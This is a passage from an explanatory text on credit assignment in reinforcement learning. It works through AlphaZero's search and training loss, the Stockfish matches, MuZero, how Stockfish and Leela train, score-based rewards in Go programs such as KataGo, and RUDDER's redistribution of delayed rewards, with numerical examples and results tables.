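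Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. The search therefore favours moves that have led to high-value positions, moves to which the network gives a high probability, and moves that few simulations have tried. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average for every move on the path.

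Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with network probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For simplicity, let u equal P / (1 + N) and let Q be 0 for an untried move. The first simulation tries A, which has the highest total, Q + u. If the network values the resulting position at −0.1, A's total falls to −0.1 + 0.5/2 = 0.15, and the second simulation tries B. If B leads to a position worth 0.4, its total rises to 0.4 + 0.3/2 = 0.55, and the third simulation follows B again and goes one move further. After 800 simulations, B might have 560 visits, although the network initially gave A the highest probability.

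The search turns the visit counts into new probabilities, π (pi). In training AlphaZero picks its move at random according to π, then searches again from the next position. It continues to the end of the game, where the rules give the result z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ (theta) to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the difference between the predicted value and the game's result. The second penalises the difference between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. The third is regularisation, a small penalty on large weights that reduces the network's tendency to memorise its training data.

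In the example, let v be 0.2 and suppose the player wins, so z = 1. The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy term is the sum of the last column, which uses natural logarithms.

| Move | p | Visits | π | −π log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 160 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.3 | 560 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.2 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.0 | 800 | 1.0 | 1.14 |

The loss is 0.64 + 1.14 = 1.78, plus the regularisation term. Training moves v up towards 1 and the probabilities towards those of the search, so B becomes more likely and A and C less likely. The policy term reaches its minimum, 0.80 in this example, when p equals π.

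If the player had lost, the value term would have been (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 and training would have pushed v down. The policy term would have stayed at 1.14, and B would still have become more likely. After a loss, AlphaGo's self-play rule would have made the move the network played less likely. In AlphaZero, the result affects the policy only indirectly, by changing the values that later searches use.

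### How search supplies a target for every move

A typical chess game lasts about 80 moves across both players, so it gives AlphaZero about 80 sets of search probabilities but only one result. The search probabilities are a dense signal, and producing them doesn't require a designer to award points for captures or king safety.

Like Samuel's backed-up scores, the search results improve on an initial estimate by taking later positions into account. The search also applies the rules exactly, so when a simulation reaches checkmate, it records the real result instead of an estimate. Early in training, when v is close to random, these endings are the only reliable information in the search. Reliable values should therefore appear first in positions near the end of the game. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then reach those positions, so reliable values can spread backwards towards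 the opening.

The value is trained directly on z without such help in the loss, as in TD(λ) with λ = 1, and z is a noisy label. A player may be losing for fifty moves and then win because the opponent blunders, and all fifty of those bad positions get the label +1. Suppose that from some position the player wins 50% of the time, draws 30% and loses 20%. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so training on noisy results does lead to the correct value. But even that prediction has an average squared error of 0.61, because each game ends in +1, 0 or −1, and averaging out this noise takes many games.

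AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess and trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 65 positions per game. AlphaGo's researchers had to limit training to one position per game to stop the network from memorising results. AlphaZero could probably use more because new games kept replacing old ones and because the same network also had to match the search probabilities, which differ from move to move.

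Chess, shogi and Go have no dice to vary the self-play games, so AlphaZero added randomness in two ways. It chose training moves at random according to π, and it added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that it sometimes examined moves the network would have ignored.

Silver and colleagues also suggest that Monte Carlo tree search suits a neural network because it averages the network's evaluations, so errors tend to cancel. Suppose four positions are all worth 0, but the network misjudges them by +0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0. The average is still 0, whereas a minimax search that picks the best of the four gets +0.3 and passes the largest error up the tree. Averaging helps less when the network misjudges a whole class of positions in the same direction. Every simulation that reaches them then returns a similar error, and training on the search results teaches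 the policy to repeat it.

All of these are estimation errors. Because AlphaZero never receives v as a reward, it gains nothing by lingering in a winning position.

### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind generated the self-play games on 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks. Training for chess took about nine hours and would have taken about five years on one chip. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It won 25 of its 50 games with white but only 3 of its 50 with black. In shogi, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo, a champion program. In Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

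AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. AlphaZero's neural network made each evaluation much slower but helped the search discard most moves early.

Critics of the chess result objected mainly to the conditions under which Stockfish had played. It had a fixed minute for every move, so it couldn't save time on obvious moves for difficult ones. It was the previous year's version and had no opening book. It also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions to reuse. At 70 million positions per second, it examined about 4.2 billion in a minute, which left roughly a quarter of a byte for each. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, which made it hard to tell whether either had an advantage. VentureBeat also noted that the claims had not yet been peer reviewed.

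In December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the peer-reviewed paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. It describes a longer match with tournament time limits, in which Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition for chess programs.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
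|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57.45% |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

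AlphaZero won the second match clearly, but with a smaller share of the points than in the first, which suggests that the critics were partly right about the conditions. It also won matches against the newest development version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening book, and from the opening positions used in the 2016 championship. The two programs ran on chips that are too different to compare directly, but AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, so a modest hardware advantage is unlikely to explain the result. A lucky training run is also an unlikely explanation, because separate runs reached similar strength.

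During self-play, AlphaZero arrived at the most popular human openings without having seen a human game. It also departed from the material values that chess programs had always relied on, often giving up material early for benefits that came many moves later. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) quotes the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had analysed thousands of the program's games, as saying that its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king".

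### What the designers still supplied

AlphaZero had the complete rules of each game, and its search used them to generate legal moves, work out the position after each one, and recognise and score the end of a game. The network's inputs also reflected some of the rules. In chess, they included castling rights, the number of times a position had occurred, and the number of moves without progress, since repetition and lack of progress can both lead to a draw.

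AlphaZero's designers also chose a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over a grid. This suits Go, where a group of stones works the same way anywhere on the board, better than chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move. For chess, the designers encoded each move as a starting square plus one of 73 ways to move from it. A plain list of moves gave almost the same final strength, but training was slightly slower.

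DeepMind's researchers also chose the search method, the number of simulations and the schedule for lowering the learning rate. They took most of the search settings from AlphaGo Zero, which had been tuned automatically for Go. The only search setting they adjusted for each game was the exploration noise, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

None of these choices rewards the program for a particular way of playing, but one changes the result it learns from. The researchers stopped chess and shogi games that went past a maximum length and recorded them as draws. A player who was slowly winning such a game got 0 instead of +1, which is an outcome error. This error probably had little effect, since the limit depended on the typical length of a game.

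### MuZero plans without the rules

DeepMind's MuZero, which appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in *Nature* in 2020, searches without using the game's rules. AlphaZero needs a simulator that can work out the exact position after any sequence of moves. MuZero learns a substitute for this simulator from experience, using three neural networks. The first turns the current board or video game screen into a list of numbers that serves as an internal state. The second predicts the next internal state from an internal state and an action. The third predicts the policy and the value from an internal state. The search then runs on these predicted states instead of actual positions.

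MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi after about a million training steps. In Go, it matched AlphaZero after 500,000 steps and was stronger by a million. MuZero could also learn games that give rewards during play. On a standard set of Atari video games, it exceeded the mean and median scores of the best earlier method, although it never played six of the games well.

MuZero's learned model makes another kind of estimation error possible. AlphaZero's search uses the real rules, so it can misjudge a position but not where a move leads. MuZero's search can be wrong about both. However, its training games still follow the real rules, and their results still correct its value estimates.

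### How the strongest chess engines now get their evaluations

AlphaZero never entered a public chess tournament, but volunteers rebuilt its method as an open-source program called Leela Chess Zero, or Leela. Like AlphaZero, Leela combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which averages evaluations. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes how Stockfish added a neural network in August 2020 while keeping alpha-beta search. The network was small enough to run quickly on ordinary processors. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations of millions of positions after a search of moderate depth, so at that point it was learning to imitate the hand-built evaluation with some look-ahead added.

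The two projects then began to share data. In *The importance of open data* (2021), Leela Chess Zero announced that Stockfish had started using a network trained on Leela's games. For Stockfish 14, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. By version 18, their training process could use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore them all.

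Stockfish is thus a student of a program that learned from results. It can also learn from the results directly. Its training software sets the target for each position to

target = λ × evaluation + (1 − λ) × game result

with both quantities on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. As *Basic training procedure (train.py)* explains, λ = 1 uses only the evaluation and λ = 0 only the result. This is a different λ from the one in TD(λ). If Leela's evaluation of a position is 0.7, the game ended in a draw, and λ is 0.75, the target is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.65.

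Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, has records of the mix used to train some networks. For a network from December 2022, λ started at 1 and ended at 0.75, according to the site's *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614* (2022), so the game result had no direct weight at the start and a quarter of the weight at the end. A network from September 2023 was trained in six stages. Its λ was 1 in the first stage and ended at 0.75 in the second, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230922-1726* (2023). In these two recipes, most of the training signal was another program's forecast, though later networks may use a different mix.

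A forecast is a less noisy label than a game result. A drawn game labels every position in it 0.5, even those that one side should have won, while Leela can score each position separately. However, the student also learns the teacher's estimation errors. Including real results in the training target counteracts those errors, but only weakly when λ is 0.75 or more.

Stockfish's programmers also still choose some of the network's inputs. In November 2025 they added inputs for pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other's square (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, 2025). Like TD-Gammon's expert features, these inputs carry no reward.

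This combination has done better in recent tournaments than Leela, which copies AlphaZero more closely. In the TCEC final of September 2025, Stockfish won 36 games, lost 21 and drew 43 against Leela, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Stockfish therefore took 57.5% of the points, almost exactly the share AlphaZero took against Stockfish in 2018. Leela lost one of the games by running out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug. In the 2026 final, Stockfish faced a newer program, Reckless, instead of Leela, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) gives the score as 59–41 to Stockfish, though a participant there pointed out that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in an earlier stage with fewer games.

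These results don't isolate the effect of the training data, because the programs also differ in search and hardware. But they show that alpha-beta search can work very well with a neural network, even though the search tends to pass the largest errors up the tree.

Game results also count, at full weight, when Stockfish's developers test a new network against the old one before adopting it. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) reports the tests for a network adopted in August 2026. With very little time per move, it won 97,403 games and lost 98,082. In the test with the most time, it won 18,989 and lost 18,641. The developers accepted it because its more accurate evaluation of positions outweighed its slower speed when it had more time.

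## Choosing what counts as the result in Go

AlphaZero recorded every finished game of Go as a win or a loss, but Go games are decided by score. Each player gets one point for every location they occupy or surround at the end. White, who moves second, usually gets a bonus of 7.5 points, called komi. The player with more points wins. The designer of a Go program therefore has to decide whether the margin of victory should count in the result.

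If only winning earns reward, a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty. Once the program is far ahead, almost every move leaves its estimated chance of winning near 100%, so it has no reason to pick the move that keeps the most points. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) note in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that once victory is assured, AlphaZero-type programs often play moves that people consider clearly bad. Occasionally the program loses so much of its lead that the result changes.

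A player's lead can also shrink with little change in their chance of winning. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes games in which Black starts with a large handicap advantage and slowly wastes it. Black's estimated chance of winning stays above 90% for most of the game, then collapses when the expected score turns negative. Losing one point might lower the chance of winning by 5 percentage points early in a game but by 50 near the end.

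A record of wins and losses is the right result to train on if the designers only want the program to win. If they want it to show students the best move, the record contains an outcome error, because a careless win counts the same as a perfect one.

Suppose a program can choose between a safe move that wins 99% of games by 1 point and a bold move that wins 95% by 20 points. For simplicity, assume each move loses by the same margin when it fails.

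| | Safe move | Bold move |
|---|---|---|
| Expected win reward | 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Expected margin | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.98 | 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 18 |

The safe move is better when the reward is for winning, but the bold move has a far higher expected margin, even though it loses five times as often. The assumed size of the losses hardly matters, because the bold move's losses would have to average more than 360 points before the safe move had the higher expected margin, and a full-size board has only 361 locations.

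### Training on the score difference

In principle, a Go program could maximise its margin without losing any games it should win. Go involves no chance, so under perfect play every move leads to one definite score. If a winning move exists, the move with the highest score also wins. But Go programmers widely believed that training on the score did not work. Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) tested that belief in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*.

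Researchers trained a version of Leela Zero, an open-source program built to reproduce AlphaZero's method in Go, to predict the score difference on the small 9×9 board. They compared it with SAI, a program derived from Leela Zero that had learned from wins and losses through the same training pipeline. The score-trained program learned to play valid Go but levelled off about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, which means it would be expected to win less than one game in 5,000 against it. Switching to a larger network after 900,000 self-play games brought no relevant improvement over the next 400,000. A strong amateur who analysed the program's style found that it could not sacrifice points to improve its chances of winning.

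This is strong evidence that the score-trained program was worse. It is less clear how much of the gap came from the reward, because Pasqualini and colleagues trained only one such program, and SAI also represents its chance of winning differently from Leela Zero.

Their theoretical explanation is about risk. Suppose a player is on course to lose by 5 points. A quiet move loses by 5 for certain, while a complicated one wins by 5 a fifth of the time and otherwise loses by 15. The complicated move has the worse expected margin, 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 15 = −11, but it is the only one that can win. A player who is behind and wants to win should therefore seek moves with a wide spread of possible scores. The expected margin ignores this spread, so a program that maximises it chooses the quiet move and loses.

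The mathematics magazine Chalkdust analyses a coin game that shows this effect in isolation. Each coin a player flips adds or removes one point with equal probability, so the expected final score is zero whatever the player does. The best strategy is still to gamble heavily when behind and to stop flipping at a score of 6 or more.

Go has no randomness, but Pasqualini and colleagues propose that a deterministic game behaves like a random one for a program that can only estimate its outcome. If the program can't predict whether a group of stones will survive, its estimate of the score is uncertain, much as if a coin toss decided the group's survival. They checked this idea in AlphaZero-like software with the help of a human expert.

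Tree search adds to the problem because it averages the values of the positions it reaches. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) points out that a small chance of a very large win can outweigh a near-certain half-point win. If 30% of the simulations after a move end in a win by 60 points and 70% in a loss by 20, the average is +4, which is higher than the +0.5 for a guaranteed half-point win. Some of those large wins may depend on replies that no competent opponent would choose.

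A score reward doesn't always produce weaker play. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two rewards for the same kind of tree search in Carcassonne, a board game in which players lay randomly drawn tiles. With 400 simulations per search, the version that used score differences won 45 of 50 games when it moved first and 48 of 50 when it moved second. One plausible reason is that scores carry more information than wins and losses, which barely distinguish similar moves after a few hundred simulations. The comparison also tested search alone, whereas Pasqualini and colleagues trained a network.

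*SAI* (2019) describes a program that estimates the margin while still learning from wins and losses. Its network predicts how a player's chance of winning would change if the player received or gave up points. If giving up 12 points would lower that chance to 50%, the estimated lead is 12 points. The program can then choose its moves as if it had already given up some of that lead, so careless moves again lower its estimated chance of winning.

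### How KataGo learns from the finished board

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, follows AlphaZero's training cycle but records more about each finished game. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu estimates that this took about a fiftieth of the computation ELF OpenGo had needed.

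KataGo's network still predicts the winner and the search's move probabilities. It also predicts who will own each location at the end and how likely each final score is. KataGo never resigns a training game, so the rules can supply both answers. Apart from rare shared points, the ownership part of the training loss is

−(1.5 / b²) × the sum of log ô over all locations

where b is the width of the board and ô is the probability the network gave to the location's eventual owner.

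Suppose the network gives Black an 80% chance of winning, largely because it gives Black a 90% chance of keeping a corner worth 20 points. White captures the corner and wins. The result alone shows only that 80% was too high. In the ownership sum, each of the 20 corner points contributes −log 0.1 = 2.30. If the network gave 95% to the correct owner of each of the other 341 points, each of those contributes only 0.05. The corner covers less than 6% of the board but accounts for about 72% of the ownership loss, so training mostly corrects the network's prediction for that corner. AlphaZero's search helps assign credit among moves, while KataGo's ownership targets assign it among parts of the board.

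Wu used two penalties to train the network's score forecast. The first depends only on the probability the network gave to the exact final score, so a forecast concentrated 2 points away can receive as large a penalty as one concentrated 20 points away. The second grows with the distance between the forecast and the final score, which moves the forecast towards the right range.

To measure what these targets contributed, Wu trained a version without them for about two days. After the same amount of self-play computation, this version was rated 1139 and the full program 1329, which means the full program would score about 75% against it. Training without the targets took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, the largest effect among the six components Wu tested. The targets were still helping at the end of these runs, when the networks had reached roughly the level of human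 professionals. Wu removed the ownership and score targets together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

The ownership loss measures how accurate the forecast is, so it doesn't reward KataGo for owning territory. The loss is low even when the network correctly predicts that KataGo will lose a corner. It also doesn't encourage moves that make ownership easier to predict, because the policy learns from the search's choices and the search's formula doesn't use the ownership forecast.

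The targets can still affect play indirectly. Training on them changes the network layers that also produce the win forecast, and this made KataGo's forecast more accurate. Badly chosen targets could make the forecast less accurate by taking up too much of the network's training, but winning would remain the goal. Wu used rough guesses to set the weights of the extra terms, aiming for them to typically have 10% to 40% as much influence on training as the main terms.

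### The score term in KataGo's search

KataGo does have a separate incentive to win by more. For a final margin of x points, its search maximises the expected value of

u = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rises with the margin but flattens out, so it stays between −c and +c. Wu set c to 0.5 at the start of the main training run and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. The curve is steepest at x₀, so KataGo sets x₀ to its current estimate of the score at the start of each search. When that estimate is a 40-point loss, an improvement of 5 points adds about 0.08 to u. If x₀ stayed at 0, the same improvement would add only about 0.02.

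With c = 0.5, every win is worth more than 0.5 and every loss less than −0.5. A program that could foresee the result of every move would never choose a loss over a win, and would use the margin only to choose between moves with the same result. But KataGo has to work with probabilities, so the score term can lead it to choose a move with a lower estimated chance of winning.

Take the safe and bold moves again, on a full-size board with x₀ = 1. A win by 20 adds 0.25 for the score, since (20 − 1)/19 = 1, and a loss by 20 subtracts about 0.27. The bold move's total is

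0.90 + 0.95 × 0.25 − 0.05 × 0.27 ≈ 1.12

The safe move's score term is almost zero, so its total stays at 0.98. The bold move therefore has the higher total under KataGo's formula, and would keep it until its chance of winning fell to about 89%. Even a perfectly accurate score forecast would not change this preference, because the designer has made the margin part of the goal.

The margin counts only once, for the final position, so the term does not reward KataGo for prolonging a won game. Wu added it to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps, where one side may be so far behind that all its moves seem equally bad. Wu reported no training run that removed only this term, so its effect on playing strength is unmeasured.

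### Learning from ranked outcomes

Schmidt and colleagues describe KataGo's score curve as ad hoc and tuned by hand, though they accept that it works well. They wanted a designer only to rank outcomes, without saying how much better one is than another. In their method, a player's reward is the fraction of recent training games that had a worse outcome for that player's side. If a win in 11 moves is better than 80% of recent outcomes, the reward is 0.8. As the program improves and quick wins become common, the reward for the same win falls.

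Because the rewards keep changing, the network predicts outcomes instead of rewards. Suppose it gives a 60% chance of a win in 11 moves, a 35% chance of a loss in 14 and a 5% chance of a draw. If those outcomes currently earn 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, the position is worth

0.60 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.61

If the reward for the win later falls to 0.6, the value becomes 0.49, and the network doesn't have to learn a new forecast.

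Schmidt and colleagues tested the method on the "opposition game", which teaches a basic idea of chess endgames. Two kings start at opposite ends of a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. A player wins by reaching the far end or capturing the other king, and faster wins rank higher. The game is small enough for the researchers to know perfect play, so after each round of training they matched every program against a perfect opponent.

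Programs that learned only from wins, losses and draws made moves that kept a theoretical win but delayed it, and some games reached the time limit and became draws. Even at the end of training, these programs didn't hold out as long as possible in lost positions. A program with a hand-tuned reward for speed quickly learned to play perfectly, but it had trained on the same formula the researchers used to score the matches. The ranking method started slowly because its first games were random, but it too learned to play optimally, and it did so without that formula. The experiment shows that the method can work in a very small game. Schmidt and colleagues considered Go a natural next use but did not test the method there.

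A ranking also doesn't remove the trade-off between winning more often and winning by more. Recent results now determine how much a larger margin counts. Suppose a 1-point win beats 55% of recent Go results and a 20-point win beats 95%, while losses by those margins beat 45% and 5%. The safe move, which wins by 1 point 99% of the time and otherwise loses by 1, then scores 0.99 × 0.55 + 0.01 × 0.45 ≈ 0.55 on average. The bold move, which wins by 20 points 95% of the time and otherwise loses by 20, scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.91. The program therefore chooses the bold move, which loses more often, even though the ranking places every win above every loss.

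Schmidt and colleagues offer an optional bonus that widens the gap between wins and losses, but the designer has to choose its size. In their test, the program with the bonus learned faster at first, then stalled for a while below perfect play.

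## RUDDER divides a delayed reward among earlier moves

KataGo can assign credit to parts of the board because the rules of Go determine who owns each point when the game ends. Most tasks have no such record, and a reward may arrive hundreds of steps after the action that earned it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposes return decomposition for these tasks. A neural network learns to predict an episode's return from the steps taken so far. Each time the prediction changes, the learner receives the change as the reward for that step.

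Researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria designed RUDDER to avoid two difficulties. A temporal-difference learner has to pass information about a late reward back through every step in between, and they proved that the number of updates this takes can grow exponentially with the delay. A learner that averages complete returns avoids that problem, but each return also reflects everything else that happened in the episode, so the learner needs many episodes to average out the noise.

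### A key and a door

Suppose a learner has five steps to pick up a key and open a locked door. It earns 1 if the door opens and 0 otherwise. In a successful episode, the network's predictions might develop like this, starting from 0 before the first step:

| Step | Action | Predicted return | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks towards the key | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Picks up the key | 0.7 | 0.5 |
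| 3 | Walks towards the door | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | Reaches the door | 0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | Opens the door | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

Picking up the key earns half the reward, three steps before the door opens. If the learner had then wandered off and run out of time, the predictions might have been 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The rewards would have been 0.2, 0.5, 0, −0.4 and −0.3, which sum to 0. Picking up the key still earns 0.5 in this failed episode, and the penalties go to the later steps in which the learner failed to use it.

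If 0.7 is an accurate prediction, the rewards after the key average out to zero. The learner then gains 0.3 in 70% of episodes and loses 0.7 in the other 30%, and 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. It can therefore judge the decision to pick up the key from the immediate reward of 0.5, without averaging over many final results. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution *optimal* when the expected future reward is zero after every step. They prove that this happens exactly when each step's average reward equals the true value of the latest action minus that of the previous action. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the same condition to language models' written reasoning.

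RUDDER's predictor is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads an episode one step at a time and stores selected information in memory cells. An ordinary network would make a fresh estimate at every step. If those estimates went from 0.70 to 0.74 and then to 0.69, the learner would get +0.04 and −0.05 for actions that changed nothing. An LSTM's prediction tends to change only when the network stores something new. Its errors at neighbouring steps are also similar, so they largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next, much as TD-Gammon's errors cancelled when it compared moves.

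A good predictor can still give credit to the wrong step. The current state often shows whether the learner is carrying the key, so a network could predict the result from the final state and ignore the moment when the learner picked up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away". They address it by feeding the network the changes between successive states. The key indicator changes only once, so the network has to store that event to predict the result later.

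### How an irrelevant coin earns credit

The network learns which events predict success, and some of them may not cause it. Suppose a coin lies near the start and has no effect on the door. By chance, the learner picks up the coin in all of its first few successful episodes and in none of its failures. The network may then raise its prediction as soon as the learner takes the coin. The predictions in the next success might be 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, so the rewards are 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.3. The total is still 1, but 0.3 of the key's credit has gone to the coin.

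This is an estimation error, and more varied episodes can correct it. If the learner takes the coin but never finds the key, the predictions might be 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The rewards are then 0.5, 0, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, which sum to 0. Training on this episode lowers the prediction that follows the coin. RUDDER's training also favours episodes that the network predicted badly, such as this one. Until such an episode occurs, the data contain no evidence against crediting the coin. Sparse rewards make the coincidence more likely because there are few successes to compare.

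How much the coin harms learning depends on how the learner uses its rewards. A learner that adds up all the rewards in an episode values the coin alone at zero. But some versions of RUDDER judge an action only by its immediate reward, so they rate the coin (0.5) above the key (0.2). Arjona-Medina and colleagues derive this shortcut for an optimal redistribution, and for other cases they offer a version that also estimates the expected future reward and corrects for it.

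### When redistribution keeps the best policy

Two versions of a task are *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Policies therefore rank in the same order in both versions, and the best policies are the same. Redistributing the reward produces a return-equivalent task if the step rewards in every episode sum to that episode's true return.

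Differences between predictions don't quite meet that condition, because they sum to the final prediction. If the door opens but the network's last prediction is 0.8, the step rewards sum to 0.8. RUDDER's theory therefore adds a last reward equal to the true return minus the sum of the step rewards, which here is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the lock had jammed and the door had stayed shut, the last reward would have been −0.8.

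With this correction, the best policy stays the same even if the predictor is very inaccurate. A network that always predicted 0, for example, would leave the whole reward at the end. As with potential-based shaping, this doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best policy, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that convergence to it is difficult to prove.

Without the correction, a wrong predictor can change which behavior is optimal. Suppose the network's final prediction is 0.9 whenever the learner stands at the door holding the coin, whether or not the door opens. The learner then receives a reward of 0.9 just for standing there. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which reimplements RUDDER for a comparison, describes the step rewards as summing to the predicted return, which only approximates the true one. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) divides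 the result of a conversation among its turns so that the shares sum exactly to the result. It uses potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at the start and end, so the final turn receives the result minus the credit already assigned.

### RUDDER's artificial tasks

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three small tasks, each to expose a weakness in a different kind of rival method. One of them, Trace-Back, is a grid task where only the first two moves matter. Moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, for a return of 100. Any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. The learner has to discover that the opening with the worse immediate reward is better overall.

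The researchers counted the episodes each method needed before its average return exceeded 90. They compared RUDDER with potential-based shaping and with look-back advice, a related method whose potential can also depend on the action. Q(λ) is a temporal-difference method that learns the values of actions.

| Method | Average episodes, delay of 6 steps | Average episodes, delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
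| RUDDER (two versions) | 727 and 996 | 1,049 and 1,159 |
| Look-back advice (best version) | 4,036 | 35,852 |
| Potential-based shaping (best version) | 11,397 | 170,455 |
| Q(λ) | 14,720 | 186,874 |

The longer delay barely affected RUDDER but made shaping take about fifteen times as long. The potentials for shaping came from RUDDER's own predictions, so better information doesn't explain RUDDER's advantage. The researchers think shaping was slower because it keeps the original reward at the end of the episode, so the learner still has to carry its value back to the first two moves.

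The Trace-Back comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, the Monte Carlo method, which learns from complete returns and doesn't need to pass values back. According to the paper's appendix, it solves this task very fast. RUDDER did beat the Monte Carlo method in the other two tasks. In one, the learner chooses between two branches of a tree and then moves through it at random, which makes the returns noisy. In the other, it has to approach a bomb and defuse it instead of running away. Together, the three tasks are good evidence that RUDDER can handle long delays and noisy returns, at least when the task is small and the delayed reward has a simple cause.

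### The results on Atari games

The larger test used 52 Atari video games. The researchers compared PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps, with PPO plus RUDDER. They kept the settings they had tuned for PPO alone, and trained each version on 200 million frames per game, with three runs.

RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and the baseline in 20. At the end of training, RUDDER had the higher score in 29 games and the baseline in 23. If a coin toss decided which method scored higher in each game, RUDDER would win at least 29 of the 52 games about a quarter of the time. The results therefore provide little evidence that RUDDER helps in a typical Atari game.

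RUDDER helped much more in the four games that the researchers chose for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, for example, the score arrives only after the turn, and RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball.

| Game | PPO, final score | PPO with RUDDER, final score |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

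In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, RUDDER rewarded surfacing for oxygen, which earns no points at the time. But it scored only 23,367 in Gopher, compared with the baseline's 102,916, and less than half the baseline's score in Hero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues traced most of the failures they examined to the LSTM, which produced spurious rewards in Hero, overfitted to the first levels of Q*bert and suffered from explaining away in Double Dunk. In Montezuma's Revenge, both RUDDER and the baseline scored 0 because they never found a reward to redistribute.

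The Atari version calculated step rewards during a game, before the true return was known. To limit the harm from bad predictions, it mixed the redistributed reward with the original one according to the network's recent accuracy. With returns scaled to range from −10 to 10, an error of 1 in the final prediction gave the two rewards equal weight, and an error of 2 or more switched the redistributed reward off. This safeguard is sensible but weaker than the exact correction in the theory.

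### Fitting a score to every step

Later methods mostly dropped the running prediction. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, describe a simpler approach based on least squares. A model gives a score r̂ to every combination of state and action, and training adjusts the scores to reduce

(R − [r̂(s₁, a₁) + r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + r̂(s_T, a_T)])²

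where R is the episode's return. The scores then replace the original reward. The method assumes that the return is roughly a sum of separate contributions, as it is for the distance a robot runs or the number of products a factory makes.

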